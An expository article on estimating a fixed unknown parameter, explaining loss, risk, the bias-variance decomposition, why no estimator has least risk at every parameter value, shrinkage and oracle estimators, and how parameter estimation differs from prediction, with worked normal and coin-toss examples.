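# Estimating a Fixed Unknown Parameter and Minimising Expected Loss

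## Unknown parameters, estimators and expected loss

Estimation is the part of statistics that uses data to approximate an unknown quantity, such as the average income of a city's residents, the frequency of a radio signal or the probability that a coin lands heads. Statisticians call the quantity a parameter when it describes the distribution that the data came from. An estimator is a rule for turning data into a guess at the parameter. Data vary by chance, so the guess will usually be off. Much of estimation theory compares estimators by how far off they are on average.

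The statistician Jerzy Neyman described two practical settings for estimation in *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation* (1937). In one, nobody can examine a whole population, so a statistician draws a sample from it to estimate, say, the mean of some characteristic. In the other, an experiment gives different results each time under apparently identical conditions, and the statistician needs to estimate a number in the mathematical description of the experiment. Neyman's example was counting alpha particles from a radioactive substance, which physicists modelled with a single unknown number, the average lifetime of an atom.

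### Models and parameters

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions, any one of which might have produced the data. It is usually written {P_θ : θ ∈ Θ}, where θ labels each distribution and the parameter space Θ is the set of allowed labels. The working assumption, as stated in *The Concept of Statistical Evidence* (2024), is that the distribution at the true value of θ produced the data.

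θ really is only a label. *Rethinking Mean Square Error* (2024) separates the parameterisation, which is the function that assigns labels to distributions, from the parameter, which is the label that a given distribution receives. One could label a coin by its odds of heads, p/(1 − p), in place of its probability of heads, p. The coin with p = 0.8 would then have the label 4, and nothing about the coin would have changed.

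Fisher (1922), in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, justified working with such families by what he took to be the purpose of statistics, the reduction of data. This means replacing a mass of numbers too large to take in with a few that keep the relevant information. To do this, the statistician imagines an infinite population, treats the data as a random sample from it, and describes the population by a small number of parameters. A normal (bell-shaped) distribution has two, its mean and standard deviation. A pair of correlated normal variables has five, though a researcher often wants only the correlation.

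Before estimating a parameter, the statistician has to assume a family of distributions. Fisher called choosing this family the problem of specification and left it to the practical statistician, with tests of fit as a check. Hoff (2013), in *Statistical decision problems*, defines the model as a family that "we hope" includes the process that produced the data. If the family does not include that process, it has no true θ to estimate.

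Two simple problems illustrate these ideas.

- **Example A.** Someone measures a quantity θ ten times. Each measurement equals θ plus an error. The errors are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 (variance is the average squared distance from the mean). The model is the family of normal distributions with variance 1, and θ can be any real number.
- **Example B.** Someone tosses a coin 25 times. The coin lands heads with the same unknown probability p on every toss, and the tosses are independent. Here the parameter is p, which lies between 0 and 1.

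### Why the parameter is fixed

Suppose a second person repeats Example A with the same instrument and the same object. The ten readings and their average will be different, but θ will be the same. The probabilities in the model describe how the data vary over such repetitions. Because θ does not vary, engineers call it a nonrandom parameter. In *Stochastic Processes, Detection and Estimation*, Willsky, Wornell and Shapiro (2003) write the density of the data y as p(y; x), with a semicolon, when x is a nonrandom parameter, and they define no probability density for x.

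An unknown quantity need not be random. Neyman's 1937 paper gives the 1000th decimal of π as an example. Neyman did not know the digit, but it was not a random variable, since no random experiment had any bearing on it. The digit was 9 before anyone had computed it. A digit drawn at random from the expansion of π is a random variable, and the 1000th decimal is one of the values it can take. Neyman treated the average income of Londoners in 1935 in the same way. The probability that it lay between £100 and £300 was either zero or one, and the only way to learn which was to find out the income.

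Neyman acknowledged that this depends on the meaning of probability. Under Harold Jeffreys's theory, that statement about London incomes could have any probability between 0 and 1, depending on earlier economic knowledge. Neyman thought that several theories of probability could be legitimate, just as Euclidean and non-Euclidean geometry both are. Under his own theory, putting a probability distribution on θ (a prior) makes sense only if a random process generated θ, which he thought was very rare.

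### Estimators and estimates

Fisher complained in 1922 that statisticians used one name for two things. "The mean", "the standard deviation" or "the correlation coefficient" could refer to the true value, which one can only estimate, or to the value calculated from a sample. He thought this "purely verbal confusion" had kept people from stating statistical problems clearly. Some writers treated the true value as if it were subject to error. Fisher also blamed the confusion, more than anything else, for the survival of inverse probability, the practice of reasoning from data to the probabilities of their causes. He proposed using "parameter" only for the true value and "statistic" for the value calculated from the sample. In Example A, "the mean" could be θ, which has no error, or the average of the ten readings, which nearly always has some.

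Later writers distinguished the calculation from its result. An estimator is a function, δ, that assigns a number to every possible data set, and an estimate is the number δ(x) that it gives for the observed data set x. For example, "add the ten readings and divide by ten" is an estimator, and the 3.2 it gives for a particular set of readings is an estimate. Willsky and colleagues stress that the statistician chooses a whole function, not a single value. This matters for judging quality because nobody can tell whether a single estimate is close to θ without knowing θ, but a statistician can study in advance how the rule behaves over all possible data sets.

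The definition lets in a great many functions. Hoff lists three for estimating an unknown mean from n observations:

- the sample average;
- a weighted average, with weight n/(n + 1) on the sample average and weight 1/(n + 1) on some number μ₀ picked beforehand;
- μ₀ itself, whatever the data.

The third ignores the evidence completely, but it is still an estimator.

### Loss and risk

To compare estimators, we need a loss function L(θ, a), which measures how bad it is to report a when the true value is θ. It is never negative, and it is zero when a = θ. The most common choice is squared error, (a − θ)².

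Neyman (1956), in *Note on an Article by Sir Ronald Fisher*, traced the idea of expected loss to Laplace and Gauss. Gauss compared measurement to a game of chance in which the player can only lose. Every error brings a loss, and the risk of the game is the sum of the possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. The loss can't be the error itself, because negative errors would then count as gains. It has to be a function of the error that is always positive, and Gauss chose the square as the simplest of the infinitely many such functions. Laplace had used the absolute value of the error, which Gauss said was no less arbitrary than his own choice.

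The choice of loss function affects how heavily large errors count relative to small ones. One error of 2 adds as much loss as sixteen errors of 0.5 under squared error, but only as much as four under absolute error. Willsky and colleagues also consider a loss that is 0 for errors within some tolerance and 1 for all others, however large.

Abraham Wald built the general theory around this idea. His first version, which covered both estimation and hypothesis testing, dates to 1939, according to a biography on the University of St Andrews website. In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), Wald called the loss a weight function and took it as given along with the problem. He conceded that numerical losses can be hard to assign, especially when deciding whether to accept a scientific hypothesis.

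A loss function has no randomness in it, as lecture notes on decision theory from the University of Washington (2026) point out. Randomness enters once an estimator is applied to random data: the same estimator does well on one data set and badly on another. The risk of an estimator removes this variation by averaging over data sets:

R(θ, δ) = E_θ[L(θ, δ(X))]

Here X stands for the data before anyone has seen them, and E_θ is the average over all the data sets that the distribution at θ could produce, each weighted by its probability. θ stays put throughout. The result is therefore a function of θ, with one value of the risk for each value the parameter might have. (Wald's own definition added the expected cost of collecting the observations. If everyone works from the same ten readings, that cost is the same for every estimator and drops out of the comparison.)

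Hoff gives two reasons for using the average loss rather than the median or the worst loss in a hundred. The first is that the average loss determines the total loss in the long run, which matters if one judges a procedure by imagining many uses of it. The second comes from the theory of rational choice. Suppose θ = 0 and there are two gambles. The first gives the estimate 0.1 with probability 0.9 and 0.6 with probability 0.1. The second gives 0.2 with probability 0.7 and 0.3 with probability 0.3. Someone who must avoid any estimate above 0.5 may prefer the second, and someone who gains a lot from being within 0.1 of θ may prefer the first.

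Suppose a person can rank all such gambles consistently, and the ranking obeys two axioms. First, if the person prefers one gamble to another, mixing each with the same third gamble in the same proportions does not change the preference. Second, no gamble is infinitely better than another. A theorem then guarantees that there is a loss function for which the person prefers one gamble to another exactly when the first has the smaller expected loss.

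The theorem supports taking an average, but it does not determine which loss to use. The first gamble has the smaller expected loss under squared error (0.045 against 0.055), but the second does under the fourth power of the error (about 0.004 against 0.013). Hoff also notes a standard objection that the first axiom makes a dislike of uncertainty irrational.

### Bias and variance

Under squared error the risk has its own name, mean squared error, and it splits into two parts. Write m for the average value of the estimator over repeated data sets, m = E_θ[δ(X)]. The bias is m − θ, the amount by which the estimator is off on average. The error on any one data set is then

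δ(X) − θ = (δ(X) − m) + (m − θ).

Squaring both sides and averaging gives three terms:

E_θ[(δ(X) − θ)²] = E_θ[(δ(X) − m)²] + 2(m − θ) E_θ[δ(X) − m] + (m − θ)².

The middle term vanishes, because m − θ is a constant and δ(X) − m averages to zero by the definition of m. The first term is the variance of the estimator and the last is the square of its bias. So

mean squared error = variance + bias².

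An estimator is unbiased if its bias is zero whatever θ is, and its risk is then simply its variance.

The average of the ten readings in Example A is unbiased, since each reading has expected value θ. The variance of a sum of independent readings is the sum of their variances, here 10. Dividing the sum by 10 divides its variance by 100, so the average has variance 0.1. *Non-Random Parameter Estimation* (Brown, 2011) gives the general formula, σ²/n for n readings with error variance σ². The risk of the average is 0.1 at every value of θ, and a typical error is about √0.1, or 0.32.

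With n = 10, Hoff's weighted average has a variance of (10/11)² × 0.1, or about 0.083, which is lower than the sample mean's 0.1. Its bias is (μ₀ − θ)/11. If θ equals μ₀, the bias is zero and the risk is 0.083. If θ is 3 units away from μ₀, the squared bias adds about 0.074 and the risk rises to 0.157. The constant estimator μ₀ is the extreme case, with no variance and a bias as large as the distance from μ₀ to θ.

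Willsky and colleagues explain that a statistician generally cannot correct a biased estimator of a nonrandom parameter θ by subtracting its bias, because the bias depends on θ, which is unknown.

In Example B, heads count as 1 and tails as 0. The natural estimator of p is the share of heads in the 25 tosses, which is also unbiased. A single toss has variance p − p² = p(1 − p), so the share of heads has risk p(1 − p)/25. This is 0.01 for a fair coin and 0.0036 for a coin with p = 0.9. Unlike the risk of the average in Example A, this risk depends on the parameter being estimated.

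### Two meanings of "risk"

Machine learning uses the word "risk" for a different quantity, as Kakade explains in *Risk vs Risk*, a note written mainly for his students. In statistics, the expectation is over data sets, with θ fixed, and the risk measures the quality of a procedure for learning from data. Machine learning usually starts with a given prediction rule f, whose risk is E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], where ℓ is the loss on a prediction and the expectation is over a new observation (X, Y), with f fixed. Kakade would prefer that machine learning used the word only in the statistical sense. Prediction risk is a safer name for the machine learning quantity.

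The prediction risk of an estimate can be quite different from the risk of the estimator that produced it. Suppose the ten readings in Example A gave the estimate t, and someone uses t to predict an eleventh reading. The new reading scatters around θ with variance 1, so the expected squared error of the prediction is 1 + (t − θ)². If t is off by 0.5, the prediction risk is 1.25. The risk of the average as an estimator of θ is still 0.1, because it is averaged over all possible samples, not calculated for this particular t.

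Once the risk is defined, choosing an estimator looks as simple as finding the function of the data with the smallest risk.

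## Why no estimator has the least expected loss at every parameter value

Risk is a function of θ, so comparing estimators means comparing curves. In Example A, the risk of X̄, the average of the ten readings, is 0.1 at every θ. The constant estimator that always reports 0 has a risk of θ², which is lower than that of X̄ when θ is 0.1 (0.01) but higher when θ is 1 (1). The curves cross at θ = ±√0.1, or about ±0.316. To pick the estimator with the lower risk, a statistician would have to know whether θ is within about 0.316 of zero.

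A constant other than zero can also have lower risk than the observation. Rasmusen (2021), in *Understanding Shrinkage Estimators*, compares a single observation with the constant 1,244 when the true mean is 20. The constant is off by 1,224, so its squared error is about 1.5 million. If the observation has a standard deviation of 1,000, its risk is 1 million and it does better than the constant. If the standard deviation is 2,000, its risk is 4 million and the constant does better.

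### Risk gives only a partial ordering

Wald called one decision rule uniformly better than another if its risk is no higher under any distribution in the model and lower under at least one. Some pairs of estimators can be ranked this way. In Example A, the estimator that reports only the first reading has a risk of 1 at every θ, so X̄ is uniformly better.

Wald gave a less obvious case. Someone takes nine readings with variance 1 to decide whether θ is below zero. The loss from a wrong decision is 1, or 0 if θ is within some tolerance of zero. One rule uses the sign of the mean of the readings and the other uses the sign of their median. The two rules have the same risk when θ is within the tolerance, and the rule based on the mean has lower risk everywhere else.

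However, neither X̄ nor the constant 0 is uniformly better than the other. Armstrong (2020), in *Notes on Statistical Decision Theory with Applications to Regression for Econometrics II*, says that the risk function defines only a partial ordering. Some pairs in a partial ordering cannot be compared, unlike in a complete ordering such as people ranked by height.

Two estimators' curves can cross even when a best estimator exists, because the curve of a third might lie below both. Brown says an estimator that minimises the mean squared error for all θ is unlikely to exist in most cases. A short proof gives the exact condition under which one exists.

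### The proof

We call an estimator δ* best if its risk at every θ is no higher than that of any other estimator. We assume, as the lecture notes *Estimation and convexity* (2003) do, that the loss is zero only when the estimate is exactly right.

1. Pick any parameter value θ₁. The constant estimator "always say θ₁" makes no error when θ₁ is the true value, so its risk at θ₁ is zero.
2. The risk of δ* at θ₁ can be no higher than that, and a risk is never negative. So δ* also has zero risk at θ₁.
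3. Since θ₁ could be any value, δ* has zero risk at every value.
4. A quantity that is never negative averages to zero only if it is zero with probability 1. So when θ₁ is true, δ* reports θ₁ with probability 1, and when θ₂ is true, it reports θ₂ with probability 1.
5. Suppose that some data set x has a positive probability under both θ₁ and θ₂. Then δ*(x) must equal both θ₁ and θ₂. But a function has only one value at x, so δ* does not exist.

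In Example B, a coin with two heads (p = 1) always gives 25 heads in 25 tosses, and a coin with p = 0.9 does so about 7% of the time. After 25 heads, δ* would have to equal both 1 and 0.9.

Example A needs a small change to step 5, because the readings vary continuously, so no single data set has positive probability. Any collection of data sets that has probability 1 under one of the normal distributions also has probability 1 under all the others. So if δ* reports θ₁ with probability 1 when θ₁ is true, it also reports θ₁ with probability 1 when θ₂ is true, which is wrong.

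The proof does not depend on squaring the error, so it also works for absolute error or the fourth power of the error. A loss that is zero for all errors within a tolerance breaks the assumption that only an exact estimate has zero loss, but the argument still works for two parameter values more than twice the tolerance apart.

The same reasoning shows that no estimator is uniformly better than a constant. In Example A, any estimator with zero risk at θ₁ must report θ₁ with probability 1 whatever the true value is, so it is effectively the same constant. Statisticians call an estimator admissible if no other estimator is uniformly better. *Estimation and convexity* points out that an admissible estimator can still be unreasonable, since a constant gets no closer to the truth as the sample grows.

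### When a best estimator does exist

The proof fails if the data determine θ exactly. Suppose the coin in Example B has either two heads or two tails, so that p is 1 or 0. One toss shows which, so estimating p as 1 after heads and 0 after tails has zero risk at both values. Or suppose that θ in Example A is a whole number and every measurement error is smaller than a half. Rounding any one reading to the nearest whole number then gives θ. In general, a best estimator exists exactly when some function of the data equals θ with probability 1, whatever θ is.

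Some models fall between these extremes. *Estimation and convexity* considers a reading that is equally likely to fall anywhere between θ and θ + 1, where θ can be any real number. θ = 0 and θ = 5 cannot produce the same reading, but θ = 0 and θ = 0.5 can both produce a reading of 0.8, so no best estimator exists.

In this model, though, it is possible to improve on a constant. Take the constant 0 and change it as follows:

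- If the reading x is between 0 and 1, still report 0.
- If x is above 1, then θ is at least x − 1, so report x − 1.
- If x is below 0, then θ is at most x, so report x.

When θ = 0, the new estimator always equals 0, so it still has zero risk there. At any other θ, it is sometimes closer to θ than 0 is and never further away. It is therefore uniformly better than the constant estimator.

### How much risk is unavoidable

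The proof rules out zero risk everywhere, but it does not say how much risk must remain. To find out, take two parameter values θ₁ and θ₂ that are a distance d apart. Any report a is wrong for at least one of them. If a lies a distance t from the midpoint, its two errors have sizes d/2 + t and |d/2 − t|, and their squares add up to d²/2 + 2t². So

(a − θ₁)² + (a − θ₂)² ≥ d²/2.

Next, let p₁(x) and p₂(x) be the probabilities of the data set x under θ₁ and θ₂, and let m(x) be the smaller of the two. The risk of δ at θ₁ is the sum of p₁(x)(δ(x) − θ₁)² over all data sets, and the risk at θ₂ is the same with p₂ and θ₂. (For continuous data, the probabilities become densities and the sums become integrals.) Replacing both p₁(x) and p₂(x) with m(x) can only make the total smaller. Therefore

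R(θ₁, δ) + R(θ₂, δ) ≥ Σ m(x) [(δ(x) − θ₁)² + (δ(x) − θ₂)²] ≥ (d²/2) Σ m(x).

The sum Σ m(x) is the overlap of the two distributions. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if no data value has positive probability under both. The right-hand side does not depend on δ, so the same bound holds for every estimator.

This is a version of Le Cam's two-point method, a standard technique. Hasegawa (2026), in *Statistical Decision Theory in Thermodynamics*, states it for a general loss, using the total variation distance between the two distributions, which equals 1 minus the overlap. With absolute error, for example, the two losses add up to at least d, so the risks add up to at least d times the overlap. Hasegawa applies the method to physical systems that jump at random between states. If the systems at both parameter values make few jumps during the observation, their records overlap heavily, and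 no estimator based on those records can keep the error small at both values.

In Example A, take θ₁ = 0 and θ₂ = 0.316. The joint density of the ten normal readings is a product of two factors, one that depends on the readings only through X̄ and one that does not involve θ. The overlap is therefore the same for the ten readings as for X̄ alone. X̄ has a standard deviation of 0.316, so its two possible distributions are normal curves with centres one standard deviation apart. The curves cross halfway between the centres, and their overlap consists of two tails, each starting half a standard deviation from its own centre. Each tail has probability 0.3085, so the overlap is 0.617. Since d² is 0.1, the lower bound on the sum of the two risks is 0.05 × 0.617, or about 0.031. The constant 0 has risks of 0 and 0.1 at these two values, which sum to 0.1, and the risks of X̄ sum to 0.2.

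The bound depends on the distance between the two values:

| Distance between θ₁ and θ₂ | Overlap | The two risks add up to at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.874 | 0.004 |
| 0.316 | 0.617 | 0.031 |
| 0.76 | 0.229 | 0.066 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

The bound is small when the two values are very close, because confusing them causes little loss, and when they are far apart, because the readings nearly always show which one is true. It is largest when they are about 0.76 apart, and at least one of the two risks must then be 0.033 or more. The calculation is the same for any pair of values 0.76 apart, so no estimator in Example A can keep its risk below 0.033 everywhere.

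A tighter bound is possible, because replacing both probabilities with the smaller one discards some of the loss. For each data set x, the report a that minimises p₁(x)(a − θ₁)² + p₂(x)(a − θ₂)² is the average of θ₁ and θ₂ with weights proportional to p₁(x) and p₂(x), and it leaves a loss of d² p₁(x)p₂(x)/(p₁(x) + p₂(x)). Summing this loss over x for the parameter values 0 and 0.316 gives 0.040 instead of 0.031. No further improvement is possible for this pair, because the weighted average is an estimator whose two risks add up to exactly this sum. *Two New Families of Local Asymptotically Minimax Lower Bounds in Parameter Estimation* (2024) uses this idea with two or more test values to derive bounds for losses that need not be symmetric or convex.

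### Leaving out the constants

The proof relies on constant estimators, which nobody would use in practice, so it is tempting to exclude them. Suppose that we allow only multiples of the sample average, cX̄. The variance of cX̄ is 0.1c² and its bias is (c − 1)θ, so its risk is

R(θ, cX̄) = 0.1c² + (1 − c)²θ².

The derivative with respect to c is 0.2c − 2(1 − c)θ². Setting it to zero gives the best multiple:

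c = θ²/(θ² + 0.1).

If θ is 0.5, the best c is 0.25/0.35, or 0.714, and the risk is 0.071, compared with 0.1 for X̄ itself. Multiplying X̄ by this c adds some bias but reduces the variance by more than enough to make up for it. But the formula for c contains θ, the number we are trying to estimate. Brown derives the same result for a single reading, where the factor is θ²/(θ² + 1). Rasmusen calls it the oracle estimator, because using it would mean asking an oracle for the true mean and variance.

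The estimator 0.714X̄ can be used without knowing θ, but it is the best multiple of X̄ only if θ is 0.5 or −0.5. *A Minimum Average Risk Approach to Shrinkage Estimators of the Normal Mean* (Hawkins and Han, 1989) gives √((1 + c)/(1 − c)) standard errors from zero as the distance at which the true mean is too far away for cX̄ to beat the sample average. For c = 0.714 that is 2.45 standard errors, or 0.77 in Example A.

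Another idea is to replace the unknown θ in the formula with an estimate of it. Hawkins and Han describe a proposal of this kind that J. R. Thompson made in 1968, which puts the sample average in place of the unknown mean. In Example A the estimator becomes X̄ × X̄²/(X̄² + 0.1). This is a different estimator from the oracle, with a different risk:

| θ | X̄ | 0.714X̄ | Oracle (needs θ) | Sample average plugged in for θ |
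|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.051 | 0 | 0.047 |
| 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.105 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.133 | 0.091 | 0.124 |
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.378 | 0.098 | 0.108 |

The oracle has a lower risk than X̄ at every θ. The plug-in estimator does much better than X̄ near θ = 0, but slightly worse at θ = 0.5, where the oracle's risk is almost 30% lower than X̄'s. The calculation that gave the best c treated c as a fixed number, but the plug-in estimator's factor varies with the readings. When X̄ is too large and needs the most shrinking, the factor is closer to 1 and shrinks it proportionally less.

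The same oracle formula can also give an estimator with moderate risk or one with infinite risk, depending on how one plugs in the data. The oracle factor equals 1 − 0.1/E[X̄²], because the average of X̄² over repeated samples is θ² + 0.1. Replacing that average with the observed X̄² gives the estimator X̄ − 0.1/X̄. Rasmusen notes that an estimator of this form has no finite mean squared error, since 1/X̄ can be enormous when X̄ is close to zero.

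No way of shrinking X̄ gives a lower risk than X̄ at every parameter value in Example A. Armstrong sketches a proof that if an estimator of a single normal mean has a lower risk than the sample average at one value of the mean, it has a higher risk at some other value. Hawkins and Han point out that a 1982 article by Srivastava and Ramkaran, which tried to show the opposite for a shrunken average, contradicts the known result.

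Rasmusen considers a slightly larger family of estimators, which move X̄ part of the way towards a target T that need not be zero. The best weight on X̄ is (T − θ)²/((T − θ)² + 0.1), and the remaining weight goes on T. If T equals θ, the weight on X̄ is zero, so the estimator is again a constant, equal to θ whatever the data are.

### Minimising the risk at one value means being certain of it

An identity in Wald's 1950 book gives the exact sense in which the optimal estimator requires knowing the parameter. For a prior ξ on θ, Wald defined the average risk r(ξ, δ) as the risk of δ averaged over the possible values of θ, each weighted by its prior probability. Now take the prior that puts probability 1 on a single value θ₁, and call it ξ₁. The average then has only one term, so

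r(ξ₁, δ) = R(θ₁, δ).

The identity hardly needs a proof, and Wald used it mainly to simplify his notation. But it means that minimising the risk at θ₁ is the same as minimising the average risk for someone who is certain, before seeing any data, that θ is θ₁.

Data cannot change such a person's mind. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each value by the probability of the data under that value, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Values that start with probability zero stay at zero. In Example A, someone who is certain that θ = 0 and then sees ten readings with an average of 7 will still be certain that θ = 0. For this person, the estimator with the least average risk is the constant 0. (A prior that spreads its probability over several values usually leads to an estimator that does use the data.)

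The constant estimator θ₁ minimises the risk at θ = θ₁, but one has to know θ to know which constant to choose. The constant's risk is (θ − θ₁)², so an error of 0.5 gives a risk of 0.25, two and a half times that of X̄. Rasmusen finds it unsurprising that someone who knows the population mean should report it and ignore the sample. He adds that a Bayesian might disagree about how trivial this is, since knowing the exact value is only the extreme case of having prior information.

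Peterson (1952), in *Uniformly Best Constant Risk and Minimax Point Estimates*, called an estimate uniformly best if it has the least average risk under every possible prior. He thought it evident that such an estimate is preferable to any other, "provided that one can be obtained". This definition is equivalent to having the least risk at every θ. An estimator with the least risk at every θ also has the least average risk under any prior. Conversely, the possible priors include those that put probability 1 on a single value of θ, and the average risk under such a prior is the risk at that value. But the best estimate under each of these priors is a different constant, so a uniformly best estimate exists only where the data reveal θ.

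Estimating θ first and then minimising the risk at the estimated value does not solve this problem, because it returns the first estimate unchanged. If the first estimate is t, the estimator with the least risk at t is the constant t. Starting with X̄ therefore gives X̄, and starting with the first reading alone gives the first reading, although its risk is ten times that of X̄.

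## How predicting an outcome differs from estimating a parameter

Machine learning also minimises an expected loss under an unknown distribution, and it works reasonably well without an oracle. The task is to predict an outcome Y, such as the price of a house, from other information X, such as its size and location. The goal is to choose a prediction rule f that makes the prediction risk, E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], as small as possible. The best rule depends on the unknown distribution, much as the best estimator depends on θ. But the data include values of Y to check predictions against, whereas θ is never observed.

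### The Bayes predictor

Suppose first that there is no X, so the prediction is a single number a. Let Y have mean μ and variance σ². Splitting the error into (Y − μ) + (μ − a) gives, by the same algebra that separated variance from bias,

E(Y − a)² = σ² + (a − μ)².

Since σ² does not depend on a, the best prediction is a = μ, and its prediction risk is σ².

Now bring X back. It sorts the population into groups, such as the players on each baseball team, and a rule f has to make the same prediction for everyone in a group. Within a group the problem is the one just solved, so the best prediction is the group's mean. Under squared loss, then, the rule with the least prediction risk is the conditional mean,

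f*(x) = E[Y | X = x].

Statisticians call the rule with the least prediction risk the Bayes predictor. It depends on the loss but, despite its name, does not involve a prior on a parameter. Bloem-Reddy's *Statistical Decision Theory* gives the case where Y is 0 or 1 and every wrong prediction has a loss of 1. The Bayes predictor then predicts 1 whenever the probability that Y is 1, given X, is at least a half.

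Averaging the identity over the groups gives the prediction risk of any rule under squared loss:

E(Y − f(X))² = (average variance within groups) + E(f(X) − f*(X))².

A rule can estimate group means well and still predict individuals badly, because no rule can reduce the variance within groups. The lecture notes *Data-driven selection of an estimator* illustrate this with the salaries of professional baseball players. A regression line, fitted to five players per team, predicted each player's salary from the team's average salary the year before. It reduced the squared error, compared with predicting the overall mean for everyone, by 5.8% for individual players but by 57.1% for team averages.

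### Measuring the loss on held-out data

The conditional mean is unknown, like θ, but anyone with examples of X and Y can measure the loss of a candidate rule. They set some examples aside, choose f without looking at them, and average ℓ(f(X), Y) over them. This average is an unbiased estimate of the prediction risk of f, whatever the distribution.

Nowak uses Hoeffding's inequality in *Statistical Decision and Learning Theory* to bound the error of the estimate when the loss lies between 0 and 1. With n examples, the chance that the average is more than ε away from the prediction risk is at most 2e^(−2nε²). For 1,000 examples, the average is within 0.043 of the prediction risk with probability at least 95%. If someone compares 100 rules on the same 1,000 examples, all 100 averages are within 0.064 of their prediction risks with the same probability. The rule with the lowest average then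 has a prediction risk at most 0.129 above that of the best of the 100.

Empirical risk minimisation means choosing the rule with the lowest average loss on the data. Nowak contrasts it with first estimating the whole distribution and then deriving the best rule from that estimate, which is often harder. The bound also applies when the same examples are used to measure the loss of each rule in a fixed list and to choose among them, but it gets weaker as the list grows.

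When a prediction rule is very flexible, its loss on the examples used to fit it can be a misleading guide to its loss on new ones. *Data-driven selection of an estimator* predicts players' salaries by averaging the salaries of ten players sampled from their team with those of players sampled from the k teams whose past salaries were most similar. The error on the sampled players was lowest with no pooling (k = 0), but the error on all the other players was lowest at about k = 10.

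None of this works directly for the loss of a parameter estimate. If the ten readings in Example A give the estimate 3.2, its loss is (3.2 − θ)², which nobody can observe because θ is unknown and more readings would not include it. The risk, however, can sometimes be estimated. In Example B, the risk of the share of heads is p(1 − p)/25, and substituting the observed share for p and dividing by 24 instead of 25 gives an unbiased estimate of it. Bloem-Reddy describes the risk in parameter estimation as "typically a purely theoretical construct", because it usually depends on the unknown parameter and so cannot be estimated from data, but that is too strong as a general rule.

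### Parameters as minimisers of prediction risk

The identity E(Y − a)² = σ² + (a − μ)² connects the two problems because it lets us define μ as the number that minimises a prediction risk. Other losses define other parameters. In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) define medians, other quantiles and the coefficients of linear and logistic regression this way. Such definitions don't need a correct model. For example, the best-fitting straight line through a population exists even if the true relation is curved.

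Where there is a correct model, one particular loss picks out θ itself. Nowak takes as the loss the negative logarithm of the probability (or density) that a candidate value a assigns to the observation. The average loss of a, minus the average loss of the true θ, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which is never negative and is zero only if the distributions are the same. (Minimising this loss on the sample gives the maximum likelihood estimate.)

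The identity also implies that the loss (a − μ)² of an estimate a is its prediction risk minus σ², the smallest possible prediction risk. Kakade notes that the same holds for linear regression, where the loss on the coefficients equals the excess prediction risk. Nobody can observe the loss of an estimate, but held-out data can show which of two estimates has the smaller loss, because σ² is the same for both. If θ is 3 in Example A, the estimates 3.2 and 3.5 have losses of 0.04 and 0.25 and prediction risks of 1.04 and 1.25.

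For m held-out readings with average Ȳ, the average of (Yⱼ − a)² equals the average of (Yⱼ − Ȳ)² plus (Ȳ − a)². Only the second term depends on a, so the candidate closer to Ȳ always scores better, and the comparison is only as reliable as Ȳ is as an estimate of θ. Example A's statistician would do better to average all the readings.

The identity makes it easy to confuse three different minimisation problems:

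| What one minimises | What one chooses | Solution in Example A |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction risk, E(Y − a)² | A number | θ, which is unknown |
| Average loss on the sample, (1/10) Σ(Xᵢ − a)² | A number, after seeing the data | X̄, which anyone can calculate |
| Risk of an estimator, E_θ(δ(X) − θ)² | A function of the data | The constant function θ, which nobody can use |

X̄ solves the middle problem exactly but neither of the others, and a different sample would give a different solution. The average loss on the sample is also, on average, lower than the loss of X̄ on a new reading. Its expected value is 0.9, while the expected squared error of X̄ on a new reading is 1.1, the sum of a variance of 1 and a risk of 0.1.

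### Estimating an estimator's risk without knowing the parameter

These two numbers differ by 0.2 for every θ, so anyone could correct for the difference without knowing θ. *Estimation of the Mean of a Multivariate Normal Distribution* (Stein, 1981) gave a much more general result of this kind, an unbiased estimate of the risk of almost any estimator of normal means, now known as Stein's unbiased risk estimate (SURE).

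For Example A, write v for 0.1, the variance of X̄, and write the estimator as X̄ + g(X̄), where g is the adjustment it makes to the average. The risk is

E(X̄ − θ + g(X̄))² = v + 2E[(X̄ − θ)g(X̄)] + E[g(X̄)²].

Only the middle term contains θ explicitly. The normal density φ of X̄ satisfies φ′(t) = −(t − θ)φ(t)/v. Integrating by parts therefore gives

E[(X̄ − θ)g(X̄)] = −v∫g(t)φ′(t)dt = v∫g′(t)φ(t)dt = v E[g′(X̄)],

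provided that g has no jumps and does not grow too fast. The risk is then the expected value of

v + 2v g′(X̄) + g(X̄)²,

which we can calculate from the data. The derivation relies on the shape of the normal density and on knowing v.

For the multiples cX̄, the adjustment is g(X̄) = (c − 1)X̄, and the formula becomes

SURE(c) = 0.1(2c − 1) + (1 − c)²X̄².

Suppose X̄ is 0.5. The estimated risk is 0.1 for X̄ itself (c = 1), 0.15 for the constant 0 (c = 0), and 0.06 for 0.6X̄, the lowest for any multiple of X̄.

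An unbiased estimate of risk can be inaccurate. For the estimator that always returns 0, SURE is X̄² − 0.1, which is negative whenever X̄ is within 0.316 of zero, even though risk cannot be negative. If θ is 0.5, the true risk is 0.25 and SURE has a standard deviation of 0.35.

Picking the c with the lowest SURE creates a further problem. For c between 0 and 1, SURE is lowest at c = 1 − 0.1/X̄² if X̄² is above 0.1, and at c = 0 otherwise. This choice is again meant to approximate the oracle shrinkage factor, but setting c to 0 when X̄ is near zero avoids the infinite risk of X̄ − 0.1/X̄. The table compares the average of the lowest SURE value with the true risk of the resulting estimator.

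| θ | Risk of X̄ | Risk of the oracle | Lowest SURE value, on average | True risk of the tuned estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0 | −0.033 | 0.033 |
| 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.071 | 0.031 | 0.128 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.091 | 0.084 | 0.138 |
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.098 | 0.097 | 0.108 |

At θ = 0.5, the tuned estimator appears to have less than a third of the risk of X̄, but it actually has more. SURE is unbiased for each fixed c, but the lowest of many noisy estimates tends to be too low.

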